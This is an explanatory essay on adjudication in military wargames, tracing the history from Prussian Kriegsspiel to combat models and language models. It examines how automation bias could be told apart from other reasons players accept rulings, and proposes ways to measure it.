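# Automation Bias and the Acceptance of Algorithmic Adjudication in Wargames and Military Simulations

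## Who or what decides the outcome of a move

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people on opposing sides make decisions and face the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, test plans and think through possible future wars. No real units move, so someone or something has to decide what each move would have achieved, such as whether a convoy got through or a bridge held. Practitioners call this adjudication, and the person or thing that does it is the adjudicator.

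For most of the past two centuries, a human umpire or a rulebook with dice decided the outcome of a move. Computer combat models took over part of this work during the Cold War, and some designers now give it to language models. Players may accept a machine's ruling because it is reliable, or simply because it came from a machine. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It is hard to judge whether players show this bias without knowing what the machine contributes to a ruling, which is often less than it appears to contribute.

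### Why a game needs an adjudicator

The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* follows the wargaming specialist Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a warfare model or simulation without actual forces, in which events and the opposing players' decisions shape each other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a very similar definition. It rejects NATO's definition, a simulation of a military operation using specific rules, data and procedures, because it leaves out the players' decisions.

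Those decisions separate a wargame from a simulation that runs without players. The ministry defines a simulation as the execution of models over time. An analyst can leave one to run unattended, then run it again with one number changed. A wargame can't be repeated in this way because people choose differently even from the same starting position. The ministry insists that a simulation is not itself a wargame, though a wargame can use one to calculate who hit whom.

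Perla's definition also shows why every wargame needs an adjudicator. If decisions are to change events, something has to turn an order into a result and give the players the new situation. Major Tom Mouat, who runs the British armed forces' wargaming school, likewise says in his slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) that players need an uncertain outcome resolved before they can know what to do next. Even in a board game for two hobbyists, the rules are the adjudicator.

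A wargame lasting several days needs rulings on resupply, casualty recovery and the rearming of aircraft as well as on combat, according to opanalytics.ca's *Adjudication*, a set of background notes for wargaming courses held in Canberra in 2020. The notes call for timely and plausible rulings, and add that plausibility depends on the audience. Some players will accept any reasonable ruling, while others object to almost any departure from what they expected.

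### Dice and judgement in Prussia

The argument over who should adjudicate is nearly as old as the modern wargame. In 1812 a Prussian nobleman, George Leopold von Reisswitz, presented a tabletop war game to his king. His son, a junior officer, reworked it into the version the army adopted in 1824 as Kriegsspiel ("wargame"). Players wrote orders on slips of paper, and an umpire moved the blocks across the map as he judged real troops would have carried out those orders. When units met, he rolled dice and read the casualties from tables.

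The tables were based on measurements. *Virtual paradox* (Brynen, 2020) describes how armies of the period tested the accuracy of cannon and counted musket hits at various ranges, which made it possible to express combat as arithmetic. Tabletop war had become what Brynen calls "a set of algorithms" more than a century before computers existed.

Later editions added many more rules, and by the 1870s officers were tired of them. Wilhelm Jacob Meckel complained that the rules kept umpires from using their expertise and could never cover everything that happens in a battle. Calculating casualties slowed the game down while barely affecting what players decided, and few officers were willing to learn how to do it. Meckel discarded much of the rulebook but kept the dice and the loss tables. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further and let the umpire decide everything. This "free"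 Kriegsspiel became popular with officers, partly because the army was short of people who could umpire the "rigid" kind. Even rigid Kriegsspiel depended on a good deal of human judgement, since the umpire of 1824 already interpreted every order and settled whatever the rules left open.

### The vocabulary that survived

Modern handbooks keep the Prussian terms. Predetermined rules, data and procedures decide the result in rigid adjudication, while the adjudicator's professional judgement decides it in free adjudication. The U.S. Naval War College compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce an initial result, which the lead adjudicator can modify or overrule.

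Rigid rules leave less room for an umpire's bias, but they only work for moves that the designer foresaw. Brynen describes a manual game in which the Red player defeated Blue's armed robotic vehicles by sending children with blankets and spray paint to blind the sensors. The umpire could judge that idea on its merits, but a digital game would almost certainly have had no rule for it. Free adjudication can handle such moves, though Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, notes that it takes a lot of the referees' time and is easily swayed by their opinions. The Naval War College's gaming department often uses it despite these drawbacks, since its operational and strategic games rely on expert judgement anyway.

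Adjudication can also be closed or open. In closed adjudication, the adjudication team reaches its ruling without the players, who may learn only the result. In open adjudication, both sides are present and talk the result through, so players at least hear the argument for the ruling. Handbooks also use "closed" in a different sense, for a game in which each side sees only part of the situation.

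Adjudication methods also differ in how they treat chance. A deterministic method gives the same result every time for the same inputs. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and the adjudicator scores 25 hits. A random method draws one result from the range of possible results. If the rounds are independent, the draw will fall between 17 and 33 hits about 95 per cent of the time, and that difference may decide whether the target ship survives.

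The UK Ministry of Defence wants chance in wargames because commanders need practice at managing risk, and it warns that nudging results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. Mouat largely agrees, but says that chance can be a distraction when the game is about the leaders' decisions, and that many successful games don't use it.

### One missile attack, five adjudicators

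Suppose a Red player orders a shore battery to fire a salvo of missiles at a Blue destroyer. Blue has put the crew on alert and readied decoys. Both orders are clear, but someone or something must still decide what happens to the ship.

An expert umpire considers the two orders and applies what he or she knows about missiles, crews and the weather. The umpire might reason that an alert ship would stop most of a small salvo, and rule that one missile gets through and puts the destroyer out of action for a week. Blue hears the result and, in a well-run game, the reason, but not any odds the umpire may have estimated. A panel can do the same job. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes both a "military judgement panel" and "senior officer present", which suggests that rank sometimes substitutes for expertise.

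In a game run with a rulebook and dice, the designer decides beforehand the chance that a given kind of missile hits a given kind of ship, with a bonus for surprise and a penalty for decoys. According to Mouat, some of these numbers rest on trials and historical analysis, which supply figures for a missile's reliability and for its circular error probable, the radius within which half the shots land. Mouat also lists personal judgement as a source, pooled from a group if necessary. During play somebody looks up the number, applies the adjustments and rolls. The players can watch all of this, and Blue can complain that the rules undervalue decoys, but Blue is in effect arguing with the designer, who may no longer be available. As opanalytics.ca notes of the strength ratings printed on game counters, the adjudicator has less to judge only because the designer has already made some of the judgements.

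In a matrix game, the odds of a move succeeding depend on the players' arguments. Chris Engle, a social worker at Indiana University, invented matrix games in the late 1980s according to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, or in the early 1990s according to opanalytics.ca. The Red player states an action, its intended effect and the reasons it should work. Red might argue that its battery is well hidden and that the destroyer has been at sea for months. Blue might counter that the crew is alert and has decoys. In many games, the umpire then weighs the arguments and assigns a probability, and a die roll decides the outcome.

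Mouat's "estimative" version lets the participants set the odds themselves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein 2026) describes the procedure: each participant privately picks a card showing odds between 10 and 90 per cent, and everyone reveals their cards at once. In a group of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the odds, because it limits the effect of extreme guesses. The group also records the spread, since disagreement about the odds is itself a finding. Using numbers avoids the ambiguity of words; according to Mouat's slides, English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. The players know exactly where the odds came from, but they may know little about the subject they are judging, such as missiles.

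A combat model needs data instead of argument. A detailed model might store figures for the missile's speed and the ship's radar and interceptors, then determine in turn whether the radar detects the missile, whether an interceptor stops it and, if not, what the hit destroys. At each step the software can compare a stored probability with a random number. opanalytics.ca works through the last step for a generic target with a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophic kill, 9 per cent of losing its mobility, 14 per cent of losing its firepower and 65 per cent of staying in operation. The computer draws 0.18321. Numbers up to 0.12 mean a catastrophic kill and numbers from there to 0.21 mean a loss of mobility, so the target can no longer move. With the same figures and draw, Blue's destroyer would stay afloat but lose its mobility.

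Weapons engineers and programmers, most of whom work far from the game, set those odds. In the United States, a joint military group on munitions effectiveness supplies much of the data and many of the algorithms. The players usually see only the interface, not the modellers' assumptions.

Some combat models, such as the Lanchester equations from the First World War, involve no chance. The equations treat each side as a mass. In their best-known form, a side's losses in each time step equal the enemy's remaining strength multiplied by a factor for the enemy's effectiveness. Turnitsa warns that these factors are extremely hard to get right. A model's output does not have to be final. The UK Ministry of Defence describes spreadsheet "combat calculators" that only inform an umpire's decision, as well as simulations that determine the outcome entirely.

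A language model takes in the scenario, the orders and the history of the game so far as text. In the system presented in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a "control" agent receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of the next month, or whatever period the game calls for. Blue would get a paragraph in which decoys draw off some of the missiles and another missile strikes the hangar. Nobody states odds or rolls dice. The model's sense of what is plausible comes from its training, as the paper acknowledges when it equates the creativity that adjudication requires with hallucination.

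### The same roll, ruled two ways

A designer can also keep the dice and have the language model supply only the odds. Epstein did this with an exercise about an AI security incident, in which a player submits an action, claims a chance of success and lists points for and against. The action succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die, after any additions, reaches a target number. In one case the player claimed 60 per cent and rolled 10. The published rules converted the claim to a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's supporting points and resources, so the action succeeded with 12. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the target. It set 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

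Those targets correspond to a 70 per cent chance of success under the rules and a 45 per cent chance from the language model. The roll was the same both times. A fair die ensures that nobody steered the roll, but not that the odds were sound. Somebody chose those odds beforehand, and a player who trusts the result because "the dice decided" overlooks that this choice did more than the roll to determine the outcome.

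Random rulings are hard to compare with algorithmic ones because a ruling can be both. Reisswitz's tables were an algorithm that an umpire worked by hand with dice, and a typical combat model does much the same with random numbers generated by the computer. Mouat lists Excel's random-number function alongside dice and cards as tools for the same job, and the UK Ministry of Defence accepts both dice and computation. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so their free rulings can depend partly on chance even though nobody set the odds. An experiment that compares "the dice" with "the computer" may therefore be comparing two presentations of the same probabilities.

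The presentation may still matter to players. Mouat reports that some people are reluctant to roll dice because they associate dice with children's games or cannot distinguish taking a risk from gambling, and also mentions cultural objections. Mouat bases this on teaching experience and gives no measurements. If this is right, some players would accept the same odds from a spreadsheet that they resist from a die, for reasons unrelated to the machine's reliability.

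### Machines that play and machines that rule

Much of the research on AI in wargames studies AI as a player rather than as an adjudicator. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI language models in the same crisis between the United States and China. It measured how often humans and models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on 16 of them and GPT-4o on only 9, and the simulated teams could be more aggressive. The second half of the game opened with the same misfiring weapon whatever a team had decided in the first, so no adjudicator, human or machine, ruled on any team's move.

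Epstein's experiment is nearly the reverse, since the players' actions come from a fixed script and only the adjudicator changes. Some systems combine the roles, as in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, where some agents play and the control agent adjudicates. Evidence about one role is of little use for judging the other. An opponent can punish a reckless player, human or machine, within the game. But when an adjudicator gets the missile attack wrong, both sides have to plan their next move around a destroyer that was wrongly removed or wrongly left in play.

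## When accepting a ruling is automation bias

Suppose the adjudicator rules that the missile has sunk Blue's destroyer, and Blue's players plan their next move without the ship. An observer would probably note that they accepted the ruling. That acceptance could mean any of four things, some of which have little to do with automation bias.

### Four meanings of acceptance

The players may just be continuing the game, giving the ship no more orders because it is gone from the map. They may find the ruling plausible, believing that a real salvo could well have sunk a real ship. They may think it fair because the adjudicator used the same procedure for both sides and listened to their argument about decoys. Or they may use it in real decisions, for instance by recommending to their headquarters that destroyers carry more interceptors.

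A player's view of whether a ruling is fair can differ from their view of whether it is realistic. A player who loses a ship to a 1-in-20 roll may think the ruling fair, having watched the die, but still consider the loss a poor guide to what would happen at sea. Another may find the loss plausible but the ruling unfair because the umpire never asked about the decoys. A ruling can also influence real decisions even if no player believed it. An analyst may count the ships lost across several games and put the total in a briefing, and the officers who read it may never learn that the players did not believe half the rulings.

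A wrong ruling does the most damage when it influences real decisions. Epstein cites a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, which described the opposite of a valid wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". Epstein also repeats a practitioners' rule of thumb that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though the rule has no traceable published source. It doesn't specify whether players accept the defeat as fair or as realistic. An explanation could easily persuade them that a defeat was fair without making it any more likely to happen in a real war.

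### Relying on a machine too much

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) ties automation bias to the machine's reliability. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) defines it more loosely, as the tendency to accept computer outputs without question. The definitions differ in practice when the machine is reliable. If a combat model's rulings are sound 99 times in 100, a player who never checks them is biased by Erskine's definition but may be behaving sensibly by Horowitz and Kahn's, since checking a hundred rulings to catch one error would use up much of the game. Horowitz and Kahn's stricter definition suits wargames better, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to know how reliable the model is.

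*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an older definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This habit leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it. In a wargame, Red might make an error of omission by failing to notice that Blue's destroyer keeps firing interceptors it used up two turns ago, because the software never raised an alert. Blue would make an error of commission by accepting a ruling that a missile with a range of 200 kilometres had hit a ship 300 kilometres away.

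In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors by building mistakes into a flight simulation. Eighty students took part, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to prompt students about six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

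The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found similarly mixed effects in medicine, where correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. So a wargame may run better with a combat model and still contain errors that the players would have caught without one.

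Skitka's students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94 per cent. Their questionnaires alone would have suggested that they trusted it too little. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They add that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. Wargame players are often in that position.

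### Things that look like automation bias

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). A Blue staff busy writing orders might stop reading the combat results and miss a mistake. Automation bias also covers the player who reads the result carefully, sees that it conflicts with the rulebook and sides with the computer. Skitka ran further studies to find out whether people who follow bad instructions never checked the other evidence or checked it and discounted it.

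Horowitz and Kahn define the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. A player shows algorithm aversion by dismissing every result from a well-tested model in the belief that computers don't understand war. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine only as far as it is reliable on the question at hand. A calibrated player might rely heavily on a combat model for the chance that a missile hits, if good trial data support the estimate, and hardly at all for how a government would react to losing a ship.

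Deference to rank can look like automation bias to an observer. If a general endorses the software's ruling, a captain may accept it because of the general's rank. If the captain would have accepted the general's die roll just as quickly, the captain is not relying on the software. The two can also mix, as when a player trusts a combat model because the service's own analysts approved it. Horowitz and Kahn call this faith in the people and procedures behind a system "confidence" and distinguish it from trust that comes from experience. Such confidence is reasonable if the analysts tested the model on the kind of engagement in the game.

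Every game also requires players to suspend disbelief. They agree to act as though a war has begun and a cardboard counter is a warship, and they usually treat rulings the same way. Accepting a ruling in this way doesn't show how reliable they think the adjudicator is. It becomes a problem if players leave the game believing that a certain missile defeats a certain ship because they spent three days acting as if it did.

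A player may doubt a computer's ruling but say nothing, to keep the game moving. By itself this isn't automation bias, since the player has judged the ruling independently. But an observer who counts objections will count the silence as acceptance, and the ruling will go into the record unchallenged. The case is harder to classify if the player would have objected to a human umpire. The silence then does depend on the machine, though perhaps only because a computer gives the player nobody to argue with. Asking the player privately at the time whether they believed the ruling would help to distinguish silent doubt from acceptance.

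A human umpire who relies on software is easier to classify. In semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire who approves a combat model's impossible result without checking it has made an ordinary error of commission, as Skitka's students did. The players may then accept the ruling because they trust the umpire, in which case the model's mistake affects them even though none of them relied on the model.

### Rulings that players cannot refuse

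Researchers developed the idea of automation bias for decision aids, whose advice people can reject. A pilot can ignore a prompt, and a doctor can override an alert. Wargame players can't reject a ruling in the same way. If the adjudicator rules that Blue's destroyer has been sunk, Blue can object, but the ship stays sunk for everyone in the game unless the adjudicator changes the ruling. Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that whoever decides how moves resolve controls the reality everyone else sees. Continuing to play after a ruling is therefore not evidence of automation bias. Researchers have to look at what players can do freely, such as challenging the ruling, privately estimating what would have happened in reality, or choosing which lessons to draw from the game.

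The lack of a right answer is a harder problem. Nobody knows how reliable rulings are about a war that hasn't happened, so nobody can say how much reliance on them is too much. Skitka's students had gauges that were always correct, but no such gauge exists for a missile attack ten years from now. Epstein's comparison of adjudicators doesn't show which ruling is right either. Even if the war happened, it would produce only one outcome, and a single hit would not show that an umpire was wrong to put the chance of a hit at 30 per cent.

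A partial solution is to test only rulings that are wrong by the game's own standards. A ruling that a missile hit a target beyond its rulebook range, or that a ship sunk on turn two fired on turn four, is a mistake regardless of what would happen in a real war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) made a similar choice in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Participants in their experiment identified aircraft with advice from a supposed human analyst or AI. When measuring automation bias, the researchers left out the harder rounds, in which the picture hid an identifying feature and participants could not verify the advice.

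This solution has a serious drawback. If a designer sets a missile's chance of hitting at 70 per cent and the true figure is 40, every ruling will follow the rules but the game will be badly wrong. Players who accept those rulings and then plan a real defence around them may be relying on the machine far too much. A test that checks only whether rulings break the rules would not detect this over-reliance.

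### Measuring reliance

When a ruling contains a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people. They borrow a method from research on advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a framework with a "judge", who decides, and an "advisor". In the version with numbers, the judge makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The formula is:

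weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a Blue player privately expects a damaged destroyer to be out of action for 10 days. The computer rules that it will be out for 30, and the player revises the private estimate to 25. The weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that the player ignored the ruling, and a weight of 1 that the player adopted its figure. If the ruling had also been 10 days, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The final estimate has to be about a real ship, because in the game the destroyer is out for 30 days whatever the player thinks.

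A weight of 0.75 may be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the player and the computer are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the computer a weight of s² / (s² + c²), where s is the standard deviation of the player's errors and c that of the computer's. For s = 10 days and c = 5 days, the best weight is 100 / 125, or 0.8, so the player in the example relied on the computer slightly too little. If c is 20 days instead, the best weight is 0.2, and the same player relied on the computer far too much. The best weight can't be calculated this way for a future war, because nobody knows c.

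Many rulings, such as whether a ship sinks, give no number for people to move towards. For these, researchers often report the agreement fraction, which is how often people agree with the machine, or the switch fraction, which is how often they change their first answer after seeing the machine's. Raees and Papangelis note that neither measure shows whether the machine's advice was worth following. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. Without a first answer, an experimenter can't tell whether people followed the machine or already agreed with it.

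*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the person's first answer to sort cases in which either the person or the machine was wrong. If the person was right and the machine wrong, changing the answer is over-reliance and keeping it is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the machine right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance.

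Collecting a private answer before every ruling would slow a wargame badly. Two simpler measures need only a list of the rulings and a record of which ones the players challenged. Over-acceptance is the share of wrong rulings that players accept, and under-acceptance is the share of sound rulings that they reject.

### A test with planted errors

A wargame could measure both by planting mistakes, as Skitka did. The designers would choose a scenario narrow enough to write the rulings in advance, make some rulings contradict the game's rules, and give every player a rulebook. They would word each ruling identically for every group of players but randomly choose, for each group, whether to label it "computer", "umpire" or "dice". Players would send their challenges privately, so that rank and the wish to keep the game moving had less influence.

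Because the labels are random, the rulings marked "computer" are on average as good as those marked "umpire". If players consistently treat them differently, the label is the reason. Kahn and colleagues also assigned their human and AI labels at random, but their participants received advice, which they could refuse.

This example uses invented figures and omits the dice label for simplicity. Two groups receive the same 40 rulings, of which 10 contain planted errors and 30 are sound.

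| | "Computer" label | "Umpire" label |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors challenged | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sound rulings challenged | 1 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Over-acceptance | 80% | 50% |
| Under-acceptance | 3% | 20% |
| Total acceptance | 37 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Rulings judged correctly | 31 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The total number of rulings a group accepted would not show much on its own. The umpire group accepted 29 rulings and caught half the errors, but a group that challenged all 10 errors and one sound ruling would also have accepted 29. The computer group's acceptance of 37 rulings out of 40 is not suspicious in itself either, because it could have been a perfect performance in a game with only three errors.

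The number of correct judgements can also mislead. The computer group made slightly more correct judgements although it missed more errors, because accepting a ruling was usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the same effect in a real experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the specifications followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7 against 69.8 per cent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 against 41.9 per cent). Correct decisions rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, which also included explanations. This was mainly because people agreed with the AI more, and agreeing every time would have made them right in 75 per cent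 of cases.

Signal detection theory can separate skill at spotting errors from willingness to challenge. Its usual measure of skill is d′ = z(share of errors challenged) − z(share of sound rulings challenged), where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. In the invented game, d′ is about 1.0 for the computer group and 0.8 for the umpire group, so the players were about equally good at spotting errors under either label. They were much less willing to challenge rulings under the computer label.

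Whether this is automation bias depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rulings were equally reliable under both labels, so their reliability can't justify the difference, but the umpire group could be the one at fault for making six needless challenges. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a needless challenge, the total harm is 8k + 1 for the computer group and 5k + 6 for the umpire group, so the computer group does worse when k is greater than 5/3. In a game that will inform a shipbuilding programme, a missed error probably does far more harm than a minute's argument, which would mean the computer group was too ready to accept rulings, though it might not have been in a quick training game.

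Players could also defend accepting the computer's rulings more readily by citing experience. If the combat models they had used before made fewer mistakes than the umpires they had met, the label is useful information at the start of the game. The designers could address this by telling players that errors are equally common under both labels. If players still accepted rulings labelled as the computer's more readily, experience would be a much weaker excuse.

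The share of planted errors also affects the result. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A game in which a quarter of the rulings are wrong may make players wary, and so understate how easily they would accept a rare mistake from a good model.

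Forty rulings per group are also far too few. If the label made no difference and the rulings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 2 challenges out of 10 versus 5 out of 10 about 35 per cent of the time. Rulings within one game aren't really independent, since players who have caught one error will probably look harder for the next. A convincing test would need many groups of players.

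## How wargame players respond to umpires, dice and computers

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the U.S. Naval War College's War Gaming Department, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that people already treat a computer's rulings differently from an umpire's. When an umpire decides whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile salvo, they say, the reasoning is in the open, and people can debate it and adjust the result. When the result comes from a model, people tend to take it as given. They call this automation bias. They also think data on future wars are too patchy to justify such trust, so the behaviour they describe would fit even Horowitz and Kahn's stricter definition.

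The article cites no experiment, survey or tally of disputed rulings to support this claim, so it is practitioners' opinion. It deserves some weight because Compton chairs the department and the other two lead the analysis of games directed by the chief of naval operations. But they were also defending the college's methods against critics who call them outdated.

They attribute this to the detailed charts, moving displays and probabilities for each step of an attack, which give a model "a veneer of scientific authority". They also worry that players who face an algorithm will try to "beat the machine". These two worries are in tension, because a player who hunts for the model's weak spots accepts its rulings as the rules of the game but probably doesn't believe that they describe a real war. The harm comes later, if that player leaves the game having learned a tactic that only works against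 the software.

Other practitioners share the concern. According to the foreword of Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers*, many senior leaders expect a wargame to act as an "electronic oracle" that quickly passes or fails their plans. Even a defence of digital wargaming, Halldale's *Wired for War (#Not)*, lists the "seductive certainty" of computer-generated outcomes as a common concern. These are also opinions, and people who attend the same conferences may have picked them up from one another. The foreword also describes leaders who want a verdict from the game, and a leader who reads only the verdict cannot notice an odd ruling during play.

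### Arguments with umpires

The other half of the claim, that people argue with human umpires, has better support. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises an online forum on adjudication that the Naval War College held for about 40 people in February 2022. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the college's games, spoke there about "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). He said that players pick apart the situation report they receive after each move. They are usually unhappy with it because they think the adjudicators don't know what they are doing, and some decide that the game is a waste of time and disengage. This is an experienced insider's observation, without counts to support it.

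According to Pellegrino, players object because they know only what their own side did, while adjudicators know what both sides did. Suppose a Red submarine has been quietly shadowing Blue's destroyer. Blue learns that a torpedo has hit the ship, but not where it came from, and objects. The ruling is sound, but the objection is reasonable given what Blue knows. So frequent challenges don't show that players are good at catching adjudicators' mistakes. Neither players nor adjudicators can settle the dispute from experience, since, as Pellegrino pointed out, hardly anyone alive knows how to fight off 20 bombers at sea.

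In the same talk, human adjudication sounds less open than Compton and colleagues suggest. In the college's large games, the players and adjudicators may never meet. The experts argue among themselves and send back the results. In one game, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, which the adjudicators turned into 214 items of feedback. A schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for adjudication, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. If a team handled 214 items one after another in the remaining time, it would have about 22 seconds for each. Adjudicators work in parallel, so each item gets more time than that, but they could hardly explain and defend every ruling to the players.

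In the typical game that Compton and colleagues describe, the adjudication team debates each engagement, sometimes with dice to help. The paper's contrast may therefore be between umpires who argue with one another and umpires who accept a model's result. That would still be automation bias, but in the people running the game. Players who receive only a situation report might not know whether a ruling came from debate or from a model. The college's umpires also use tables of agreed combat probabilities, and Compton and colleagues would let models contribute to these, so a human ruling can contain a number produced by a model.

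Some games show players the reasoning behind rulings. Craig Koerner told the forum that the student officers in the college's Halsey Alfa programme work from spreadsheet tables that every team can consult. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that runs 10 to 20 wargames a year, recommended debate-style games when players need to see how a ruling was reached, because everyone hears the argument. Will Startin described Navy games played by email, in which adjudicators have two weeks per move and try to explain the assumptions and source documents behind each result. The summaries of these talks don't report how often players disputed the rulings, so it is unclear whether showing the reasoning reduces disputes or encourages them.

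Wargamers expected disputes long before this forum. The college's textbook, *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), lets the game director settle disagreements and, in some games, overrule both umpires and machines. McHugh imagines a submarine commander who manoeuvres skilfully and fires a torpedo with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a destroyer. A free umpire, perhaps an old submariner, admires the approach and rules a hit. A rigid umpire consults a chance device, which gives a miss. A semi-rigid director may accept the miss, or overrule it because the commander did well or because sinking the destroyer would make a better game.

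This illustration doesn't show how real players behave, but the destroyer's captain could fairly complain of favouritism in the first case and of the director's motives in the last. With the chance device, the captain could complain only of bad luck or of the 80 per cent figure. If players do challenge umpires more often than computers, part of the difference may be sensible, because umpires can be wrong in ways that a random number cannot.

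Players also complain because they lost. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat tells designers to watch out for players who reason "I lost; therefore, the game is bad!" and for winners who reason the opposite. The warning comes from a teacher and again has no data behind it, but it matters to anyone comparing adjudicators. If an umpire happened to sink more of the players' ships than a computer did, players would probably object more to the umpire, whatever they thought of computers.

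### Dice and the look of precision

Jeff Appleget, who helps run wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, told the 2022 forum that dice remove ambiguity but can seem "inappropriately random". Combat results tables look less random, though complicated ones need "rule lawyers" to explain them. Spreadsheets look more precise, and linked combat simulations appear to have greater fidelity, although they can fail in many places.

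Appleget's opinion is based on long practice, as the school has run 92 games since 2009. Like Mouat's remarks about people's reluctance to roll dice, these comments concern how a method looks rather than the odds it applies.

An anecdote from a British headquarters exercise suggests that dice can also make people think harder. The blog Isegoria reposted it from an unnamed wargaming consultant. An analyst assured a divisional staff planning a breakthrough that they had a three-to-one advantage in combat power, and everyone relaxed. The consultant asked what that meant, and the analyst said about a 70 per cent chance of success, judging by past battles. The consultant rounded this to two in three, handed the general a large rubber die and asked whether he would be happy to roll it in front of his peers. On a 1 to 4 the attack would succeed, and on a 5 or 6 the whole corps plan would stall.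 The general had the plan revised to add more force.

This is weak evidence because it is a single story from someone who uses the die as a teaching prop. The general may have reacted to the blunt question more than to the die, and nobody knows whether the attack needed the extra force. But if the story is accurate, the staff had treated a ratio from a human analyst as a guarantee. People can accept a number without question when no computer is involved, so when they accept a computer's number this way, the computer may not be the cause.

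*Engagement Simulation A Method of Tactical Team Training* describes an infantry field exercise that used a fairly mechanical procedure to assess casualties. To "kill" a sniper, a soldier had to identify the sniper's number through a scope, fire a blank and call the number out. The system still needed many human trainers, but it made casualty assessment less subjective and was "generally credible to the trainees". Because this evidence comes from live field training, it applies only loosely to wargames. The trainees could see what a hit depended on, which wargame players often can't when a missile strikes their destroyer.

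### What the experiments measured

Earlier writers had generally said that computer wargames were worse than manual ones at getting players to engage as a group, but they had little evidence for it. In *An experimental intervention to investigate user perceptions of computer versus manual board wargame*, Smith, Ringrose and Barker (2023) directly compared players' engagement in the two formats. They found that it differed, and in particular that players engaged more with each other in the manual game.

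The study's abstract gives the direction of this difference but not its size, and it doesn't describe the participants, the game, the questionnaire or the statistical tests. It reports on engagement and perception but mentions no measure of whether players believed a ruling, thought it fair or challenged it, so the finding isn't evidence that players accept a computer's rulings more readily.

Engagement could raise or lower acceptance. Players who talk across a table can help each other notice that a missile has flown too far. They can also follow whoever speaks most confidently, which is why Appleget wants a strong facilitator when a group adjudicates by consensus. A computer game also usually differs from a board game in several ways. The software does the arithmetic, hides some of the rules and gives players a screen to look at instead of each other. If a comparison found that players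 challenged the computer less, it would be hard to say which of these differences was responsible.

*Going Digital* surveyed and observed users of a tabletop game that developers had converted to software because each turn took too long. The software automated the movement of certain pieces, so users' opinions of it concern faster play rather than adjudication. Epstein's experiment did change the adjudicator, but its players were scripted and couldn't accept or dispute a ruling.

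### Language models join the umpires

Language models have given practitioners a new reason to ask how players will react. At the Connections UK conference in 2025, Ruby Booth of Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre, presented arguments for and against using AI to adjudicate. *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming* (Booth, 2025) lists "player guff" as a reason to use it, along with time pressure and a shortage of trained staff, and gives "different player guff" as one reason not to.

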